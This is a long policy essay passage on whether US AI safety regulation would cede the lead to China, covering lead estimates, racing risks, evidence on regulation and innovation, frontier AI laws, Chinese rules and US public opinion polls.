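Abiri argues against deregulation because China is catching up so quickly. In his view, politicians are accepting permanent risks in return for a temporary advantage. The top American model's lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and the gap on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

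Those numbers exaggerate how much of the lead disappeared. The Arena percentages have the problem described above, and the gap on any test must shrink once both countries' models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI's average of seven months also shows that a short lead can persist for years. China soon matches each American model, but by then American companies have usually built a better one. Abiri is right that one burst of speed won't secure a permanent advantage. But a defender of the China argument can reply that the United States needs to keep moving to hold even a short lead.

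Abiri accepts that the trade might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. This could most plausibly happen if AI starts to do AI research. The same lead in months would then mean a larger gap in ability, as in the earlier example of doubling times. The American advantage in chips could widen the gap further, because automated researchers need computing power.

But the process could be slow or easy to copy. A follower that stole the weights of an American model would get the automated researcher without having to build it. Still, anyone who thinks such acceleration is likely has good reason to value a lead of even a few months. Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. These measures would also help Anthropic's business.

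### Whether China would slow too

People who use the China argument usually assume that an American rule would leave Chinese developers' speed unchanged. A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *L* be the current lead in months (in the earlier inequality, *L* meant the damage from losing it). Let *D* be the delay that a rule causes in the United States, and *f* the share of that delay that also reaches China. The new lead is

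*L* − *D*(1 − *f*).

For illustration, the lead could be six months and the delay three months. If none of the delay reaches China, *f* is 0 and the lead falls to three months. If half of it does, *f* is 0.5 and the lead falls to four and a half months. The United States stays ahead in both cases. To erase the lead, the rule would have to cause a delay of six months in the first case and a year in the second.

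China's government could make *f* larger by adopting a similar rule, either under an agreement or because it had the same fears. Neither government seems willing to slow down, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But some of the delay could reach China even if Beijing did nothing. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying each new American model, they will have to wait longer when the next one is late.

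This effect may be weak at first. A company six months behind can keep learning from American models that are already public, so a short American delay might let it catch up. Overtaking would be harder, because the company would then have nothing better to copy. If copying explains only part of Chinese progress, *f* will be lower still, and it could even be negative if, for example, the rule led American researchers or investors to move to China. Nobody has measured *f*, and it probably differs for each rule.

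A rule that delays only the release of a model would cost the American company sales, but it might slow China's progress toward AGI more than America's. The company could keep using the model in its own research, while Chinese companies could not distill it.

The formula holds only if the delay happens once. A rule that slowed American progress by 10% would set it back 1.2 months every year, which would erase a six-month lead after five years if China did not slow at all. The strongest form of the objection to regulation is that many small delays can add up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, for instance, could apply again each time a company built a much more capable model. A fair estimate has to include how often a rule would cause a delay and whether companies could do other useful work during it.

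### What leading would prevent

If the American lead shrinks from six months to three, the United States is still ahead. That could be enough if the prize goes to whoever reaches AGI first. But if the benefit grows with the size of the lead, the drop is a serious loss.

The earlier inequality compared the harm a rule prevents with the harm of losing the lead multiplied by the added chance of losing it. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by two. The rule is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Someone who weighs human extinction against lost sales will easily support the rule, but the choice may be much harder for someone who thinks losing the lead would mean a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

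Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to achieve global dominance. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to control China's population and would spread that system abroad, so he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. He also dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people. If he is right about that, most safety rules prevent little harm, and even a small risk of falling behind is a good reason to reject them.

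Aschenbrenner and Amodei also fear a Chinese victory, but they take the danger from AI itself seriously. Aschenbrenner worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, since a government with such technology might never face a successful revolt. Such a defeat would be far worse than an ordinary shift in power, because later generations could not reverse it. This is the best reason to give up a lot to keep the lead. But this fear also makes it important that the AI obeys the democracy that builds it, so it supports speed less clearly than Andreessen's argument does.

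### The dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that trying to reach AGI first would expose the United States to three dangers: China could overtake it, the rivalry could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI.

They argue that a country can enter a race and lose it. The American advantage in chips makes a loss unlikely for now, but it would become more likely if the American effort provoked China into racing too.

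The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might believe it is stronger. Rapid progress could also make a nuclear power fear that its rival will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. States have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from becoming too strong.

Rendall and colleagues admit reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centers of a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely risky. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and an AI that threatened to end nuclear deterrence might alarm a government more than those missiles did. Such an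 attack is probably unlikely, but the damage would be so great that the risk belongs in the comparison.

Loss of control is their main concern and the one that most directly affects safety rules. They argue that building AGI is faster and easier without making it safe, so a race would reward developers for spending less time on safety. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. If several groups disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody by going ahead.

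In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. The warning is notable because Schmidt and Wang had done much to promote the idea of a race.

Nobody knows how likely AI is to escape control, and Rendall and colleagues do not estimate the probability. Their argument still shows that the choice is not just between winning and losing to China, as people often describe it. If an American company wins by building an AI that nobody can control, the United States does not get the benefits that made the lead worth having. The harm from losing to China therefore has to be compared with the risks of winning carelessly, and a safety rule can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about American interests.

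### Spending the lead on safety

Some people want a large lead so that the United States can slow down later. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then use its strong position to negotiate international rules. Amodei similarly wants a long lead to provide "breathing room." The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends extending the lead to gain time and leverage to address the risks of automated AI research.

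The argument that a lead gives companies time for safety work is better than treating speed as an end in itself. An American company with a one-month lead might fall behind almost at once if it stopped to fix a dangerous fault, while one with a year's lead could spend six months on the fault and still be ahead. Safety research could also help both countries. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans too.

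Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China might attack or sabotage American projects before they succeeded, and an American government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. They also think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether such an AI would be safe. Their last objection depends on who is in office, but a future president might not be any more willing to give up an advantage.

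A lead helps safety only if the United States eventually uses it to slow down. The people Qian met in Washington could not say how long a lead would be enough, so she worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to regulate the pace of AI. Anyone who wants to use the lead for safety should therefore be able to say how long a lead, or how much danger, would make the United States start to slow down.

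The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, which makes it hard for any one of them to use the lead over China for safety work. OpenAI may be six months ahead of DeepSeek but only weeks ahead of Anthropic or Google. If it paused for three months to make a model safer, it would lose customers to its American rivals long before a Chinese company caught up. A rule requiring all of them to do the same safety work would let them use part of the national lead without giving any of them an advantage over the others. For people who want a lead in order to make AI safer, such a rule is one of the few practical ways to use it.

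## Whether regulation slows innovation

The argument that regulation would help China in the AI race holds only if regulation slows American developers appreciably. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect only in January 2026, so there has been little time to measure how such a law affects AI companies. Economists have much better evidence about older rules on employment, privacy and pollution. Some of those rules reduced innovation, but the effect depended heavily on what a rule required and which companies had to follow it.

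### French companies with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to create a works council, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Many companies therefore stop growing just short of 50. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to measure how these duties affect innovation, counted in patents.

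They found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Companies of that size might be unusual for some other reason, so the researchers also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their existing export markets. Growing demand usually led companies to innovate more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. These companies apparently passed up some growth to avoid the new duties.

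Using an economic model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduce innovation in France as a whole by about 5.8%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The harm was confined to incremental patents. A company near the threshold that innovates anyway tends to attempt something big, because a small improvement might take it just past 50 employees and bring all the new costs. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney had compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found the opposite, that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. So it is hard to guess which kind of AI research a similar burden would hurt. Aghion and colleagues also point out that they estimated only the costs of the duties, and that the duties could still be worthwhile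 if people value job security enough.

If a safety law slowed American AI by the same 5.8% and did not slow China at all, the United States would lose about three weeks of progress a year, and a six-month lead would last more than eight years. But the French figure is a poor guide to frontier AI, because it comes from ordinary companies deciding whether to grow. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a frontier developer that stayed below that level to avoid publishing a safety plan would lose far more than it saved.

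### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue for violations. By then, the 500 largest American companies had reportedly spent about $7.8 billion preparing for it, or roughly $16 million each.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so some of the apps that were never released would have found users.

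Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, then began the store's first large purge of outdated apps. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but thought the timing did not fit. They also lacked unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data.

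Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the GDPR did some damage. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Those figures are still hard to reconcile with the claim that the GDPR alone removed a third of all apps, although developers who had gone out of business could not answer the survey.

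The evidence on investment is stronger because it has a comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. A worldwide boom or slump would affect both places, so if the gap between them changed, the GDPR is a more likely cause. According to INFORMS (2021), which published the study in its journal *Marketing Science*, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those under three years old. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results.

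Fewer deals do not necessarily mean fewer inventions, and some of the money may have gone to American companies instead, which would make the gap look larger than Europe's own loss. That shift would also matter to anyone worried about a race, since money that moves to a rival is worse than money nobody invests. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or finance them alone.

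These results matter most for AI rules that restrict training data or cover start-ups. They are much less relevant to a law that covers only a few companies that already employ large legal teams. The GDPR has also affected AI products directly. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months later than in the United States. Both companies could keep developing their models during these delays.

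### Rules that prompt innovation

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argue that good environmental rules can pay for themselves. They reason that companies have limited attention and overlook many profitable improvements, so a strict rule can force managers to find savings or make a better product, gains they call "innovation offsets". When the electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, its scientists at first thought this was impossible. They then found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved the average quality of the boards.

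An American program that advised companies on efficient lighting shows that businesses do overlook easy savings. Nearly 80% of the projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not done them before joining. Porter and van der Linde cite the program in reply to economists, who often object that companies would already have found such savings if they existed. But they don't show how often a rule uncovers enough savings to cover its own cost, because they rely on case studies they chose to show that the effect was plausible.

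*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews a much wider range of evidence. It concludes that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but that the benefits do not appear to outweigh the costs for the companies that must comply. The rules also reduced trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these losses were small compared with normal fluctuations in production. In the largest study of American factories, the productivity of polluting plants fell by 4.8% in counties with strict air pollution rules, and nearly all of the fall came in the first year.

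Abiri cites both papers to argue that regulation often speeds up innovation, but the review supports only the weaker claim that regulation rarely does great harm. He also writes that investment flows toward regulated markets, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to European venture capital after the GDPR.

For AI, offsets are plausible when safety and usefulness overlap. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which later made ChatGPT much more useful. No law required that work, but it shows that making a model do what people want can also help it sell. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon has no comparable commercial reward, so companies would probably do too little of that work without a rule, and they can't expect to earn back the cost of complying with one.

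### Why Europe fell behind

*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) disputes the common view that Europe's shortage of large technology companies proves that regulation prevents innovation. It attributes the shortage partly to Europe's many languages, its smaller supply of venture capital, and bankruptcy laws that make failure so costly that founders avoid risky ventures. American law makes it easier to try again. Several European countries also enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, but California does not, so engineers in Silicon Valley take their knowledge from one company to the next.

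The timing supports her. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and no European equivalent appeared in those years, even though Europe's digital rules were much lighter then than they are now. A 2000 EU directive protected online services from liability much as Section 230 does, and the EU opened its first antitrust investigation of Google only in 2010. Europe already had a 1995 privacy directive, but it was weaker than the GDPR.

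*Bottlenecks in the DSM* (2026), from the Finnish state's innovation fund, Sitra, estimates that €300 billion of European household savings flows abroad each year because the continent's capital markets are so divided. That is roughly as much as all American private investment in AI in 2025.

Bradford's case is convincing for digital rules but much less so for regulation in general. Bankruptcy law, labor law and the enforcement of employment contracts are all regulation, and the French evidence shows that labor law can discourage innovation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, she also accepts that digital rules sometimes impede innovation. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, blames both the incomplete single market and poor regulation. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft contributed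 to the study, and all three would benefit from lighter European rules.

A comparison of whole industries over decades suggests that the United States could adopt an AI safety law without losing the advantages Bradford describes, because it would still have immigrants and venture capital. The comparison is too broad to show whether a given law would delay a frontier model by two months or not at all.

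### What frontier AI laws require

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two best-known American laws on frontier safety. The EU's AI Act has a wider scope. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| Rule | Main duties for the largest developers | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
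|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce risks, usually with outside evaluators; send regulators a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

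None of the three requires a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model, and the leading developers were already publishing safety plans. The EU code could cause the longest delay, because outside evaluators need time to test a nearly finished model.

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI regulation are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000 into line with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check that it complied. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's price, enough to matter to a small company. But high-risk systems are products such as software that screens job applicants, so the estimate does not apply to frontier models.

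As a rough estimate of the cost of a law like SB 53, a developer that hired 20 people solely to comply, at $500,000 each, would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and a tiny fraction of 1% for Google. The lost time could matter more if the company moved its best safety researchers from research to writing reports.

The industry's main complaint about state AI laws is that companies could face fifty different ones. Each state may define a frontier model or a safety incident in its own way, so lawyers have to study every law and every amendment. Two laws may also conflict, so that a company can't comply with both. A single federal law in place of the state laws would avoid these problems, even if it were strict.

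Europe's experience supports this complaint. Bradford lists differing national laws among the things that hold European companies back, and Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that investors may have feared the GDPR partly because each country enforces it separately. Sitra also counts conflicting interpretations of the GDPR as a barrier to data flows. The GDPR is a single law, so its problems should also concern supporters of preemption. Replacing fifty state laws with one federal law would achieve less if many authorities could interpret it.

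But complying with fifty laws need not cost fifty times as much as complying with one. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if lives are in danger, meets the deadlines of both California and New York. As Bradford notes, Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft applied the GDPR worldwide to avoid following several standards at once. This works as long as the laws are similar, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now are.

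Sacks's figure of 1,200 state AI laws seems to count bills, most of which never pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and many dealt with issues such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. Differing state laws are therefore a serious problem for a small company that sells hiring or insurance software nationwide, but so far a much smaller one for frontier developers.

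### China's rules for its own companies

Chinese developers face such burdens too, though people who use the China argument often assume they don't. In a 2024 column in the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke pointed out that China had been advancing rapidly in AI despite heavy-handed oversight. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Because companies have until ten working days after launching a service to register, the requirement adds paperwork but causes little delay.

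China's 2023 measures on generative AI caused delay. A company must pass a safety assessment before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Approvals then became routine, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

To pass the assessment under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions on a separate list. The assessment is partly meant to ensure that answers fit the Communist Party's values. For public chatbots, China therefore already has something close to the government approval that Altman told senators would be disastrous for the United States.

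Beijing also adopted lighter rules than it first proposed. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. After companies objected, the regulator asked them only to take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempted research and any product that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without waiting for approval, so these rules may slow it very little in a race to AGI.

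Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Social networks such as WeChat and Douyin have to check for unlabeled material. The rules add work for companies but have almost no effect on how quickly anyone can train a better model.

The crackdown on internet platforms that began in 2020 cost Chinese companies far more than any AI rule. In November of that year, regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after the company listed in New York, and later fined the company $1.2 billion. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

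The law professor Angela Zhang, whose work Abiri cites, argues that Beijing used the crackdown to push the largest companies toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. If she is right, the campaign may have helped Chinese AI. Alibaba, which paid a record antitrust fine, later built some of the country's best models. But it lost investors' confidence and money it could have spent on chips, and nobody knows how good its models would be if regulators had left it alone.

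### How the cost depends on the rule

Reporting requirements are the least burdensome kind of rule, but they can still change what companies do. Since the late 1980s, more than 20,000 American factories have had to publish their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. Porter and van der Linde write that collecting such information often leads companies to pollute less without being ordered to, sometimes at lower cost. SB 53 works in a similar way, and it seems very unlikely to shorten the United States' lead by more than a few days.

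Outside testing slows a company more if it has to happen between the end of training and release. A fixed time limit, such as the 30-day maximum in Trump's June 2026 order, keeps the delay predictable. Restrictions on data can be worse for innovation than testing or delays, because a company can't make up for missing data by spending more on legal compliance. The fall in European venture deals gives reason to expect that new companies would suffer most.

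Licensing could cause by far the longest delay. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and on the most urgent ones within six. A ten-month wait before each AI model's release would be longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, although the developer could still use the model in its research. Requiring a license to start training would be more serious in a race to AGI, because it would delay the research itself.

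A licensing rule can limit how long the regulator has to object. A company must send its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, but it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

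## What the race framing does to public opinion

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. Most also want rules for AI companies, usually even when a pollster warns that the rules could slow development. The argument that regulation would help China can turn voters against regulation only if they see a conflict between leading and regulating, so polls about leadership alone can't show whether the argument persuades them.

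### Whether Americans want to lead

In the spring of 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again chose 6 or higher. RAND paid for the survey from its own income and donations.

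The results in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) mostly match RAND's, though Americans seem less enthusiastic in Pew's survey. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and people who gave that answer might well choose 6 or 7 on RAND's scale. In both surveys, then, about three-quarters of Americans think leading matters, and roughly 40% think it matters a great deal.

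Other goals for AI matter more to Americans than competing with China. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults what the government's priorities for AI should be. About 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly under half gave competing with China the same importance. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about human control but diverged on competition with other countries. Pew found a similar gap, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considering American leadership highly important. The gap by age was even larger, with 26%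 of adults under 30 and 56% of those 65 and older holding that view.

Many Americans believe China is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. By most measures the 36% are wrong. Warnings about China may have encouraged this mistake, but it is not new. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that 52% of Americans rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for American research. The belief's effect on views about regulation is hard to predict. Someone who thinks China is ahead may want fewer rules so that American companies can catch up, or may worry less about rules because they see no American lead to lose.

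RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about the United States leading in AI but were hardly more worried about China leading. It infers that this worry comes from how people see China in general. If so, a politician could use fear of China against an AI bill without explaining how the bill would help China.

### What happens when safety has a price

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh AI safety against speed or leadership. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" for AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's organization. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a poll that Fox News sponsored. Change Research, which polls mainly for Democrats and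 progressive groups, published its own results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) and named no outside client. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the university's own survey, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a poll by Politico.

| Poll | What caution might cost, or what speed might gain | Result |
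|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME, June 2024 | Being the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% would keep safety and security rules, 9% preferred speed |
| Fox News, in Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 chose caution, 2 in 10 speed |
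| Change Research, in Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly giving up the American lead to China | A majority wanted stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% supported independent safety standards, 9% opposed them |
| Politico, in Goddard, September 2026 | Potentially falling behind | Respondents split |

The wording of the 2024 poll made caution especially attractive. The first option was "taking a careful controlled approach" by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who feared China had a good reason to choose it. The alternative was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible". Caution drew less support on another question in the same poll. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI, through "safety restrictions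 and aggressive testing requirements", while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

Gallup's result is harder to attribute to its sponsor, because Schmidt's organization wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. The same survey found that 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. However, Gallup asked whether the government should keep its rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", without mentioning China. People may be less willing to accept a delay if they are told that China would benefit from it.

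The Fox News poll did mention China, and respondents still favored caution by a wide margin. But voters can want companies to be careful without wanting a law that requires it. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

Change Research came closest to testing the China argument, because it told voters that stricter rules could mean losing the lead to China. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters still chose the rules, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a similar Change Research survey in March 2025, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development, but they did not think the competition outweighed safety.

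Politico's poll is the best evidence on the other side. Although 63% of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead. In Quinnipiac's survey the same month, 77% wanted companies to slow or stop the development of powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. The prospect of falling behind may explain much of the difference. But the Arabic-language news site El Balad reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents also put safety before staying ahead in the innovation race, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Mentioning the competition evidently doesn't always reduce support for caution, and small differences in wording could matter a great deal.

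The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives offered. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but "no regulation" is a weak alternative, and the institute described the standards as preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Support fell to 59%, with 23% opposed, when the institute asked only whether people wanted the federal government to test the most capable models for national security risks.

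In the same survey, only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes a federal law, which is compatible with a bill that sets federal standards and preempts state ones. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI (72% to 61%), so concern about foreign rivals can increase support for some kinds of regulation.

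The survey reported in Semafor's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) is weaker evidence, despite the headline. It was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that want AI companies to respect copyright. More people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But someone can agree with all of these, so the survey doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

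In a September 2026 survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which did not force a choice between the two, most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. Both would be possible if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. Some respondents may not have compared their two answers. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, had thought about the conflict and rejected the China argument. She told the Associated Press that she could not understand why Americans should be less humane about AI just because "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

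### Experiments on the race framing

Two polls can give different results because their respondents or wording differ. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages and then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, differences between their answers probably come from the messages.

Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment on the arms race between the United States and China. They divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. All four read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the two countries were investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. One group read nothing more. Each of the others also read a short news article with one of three messages:

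1. The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
2. The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
3. The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

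Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example by agreeing on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, the people Zhang and Dafoe surveyed weakly agreed with both statements, one for more military investment and one for cooperation. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Of those who favored cooperation, 29% also favored more military investment.

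The message about staying ahead of China had little effect on people's answers. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. People who read it were also somewhat more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The correlations in Appendix C of the study are both small, at −0.12 for this group and −0.06 for the group that read no article. The article quoting Hawking also warned of war but had no comparable effect, so the danger of war may not have been what persuaded people. Musk's name or the exact wording could also have mattered.

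This experiment is weak evidence that the race framing has no effect, because even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning. So Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of adding an argument to the framing, and some people may have responded to the framing itself. They also asked about military spending and cooperation rather than a domestic safety law, several years before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

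Newer experiments have studied public opinion on AI regulation but not on China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed more than 14,000 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and the preference was particularly strong in the United States. However, none of the proposals included a warning that a rival country would pull ahead.

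Messages can change people's views on AI policy. In two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. The argument that regulation might let China overtake the United States might move people in the other direction, but there appears to be no published randomized test of whether it turns them against AI regulation. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same safety bill to everyone, giving a randomly chosen group the China argument, and comparing support for the bill. A third group could read the argument and a reply to it, as voters often do in a real campaign.

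### Why the argument may work better on legislators

The China argument can stop a rule without persuading most voters. It may be enough to convince a committee chairman or the president, as when Trump canceled the signing of the testing order in May 2026. Companies direct much of their effort at such officials. Transformer notes that the companies promote the race framing in newspaper advertisements and industry white papers. Wang's advertisement to Trump linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

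Legislators also resemble the people who care most about American leadership. In Pew's survey, 50% of men and 36% of women considered it highly important, as did 50% of college graduates and 39% of other people. Most members of Congress are men, most are over 50 and nearly all have degrees. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. But these people were not politicians, who also have to think about elections.

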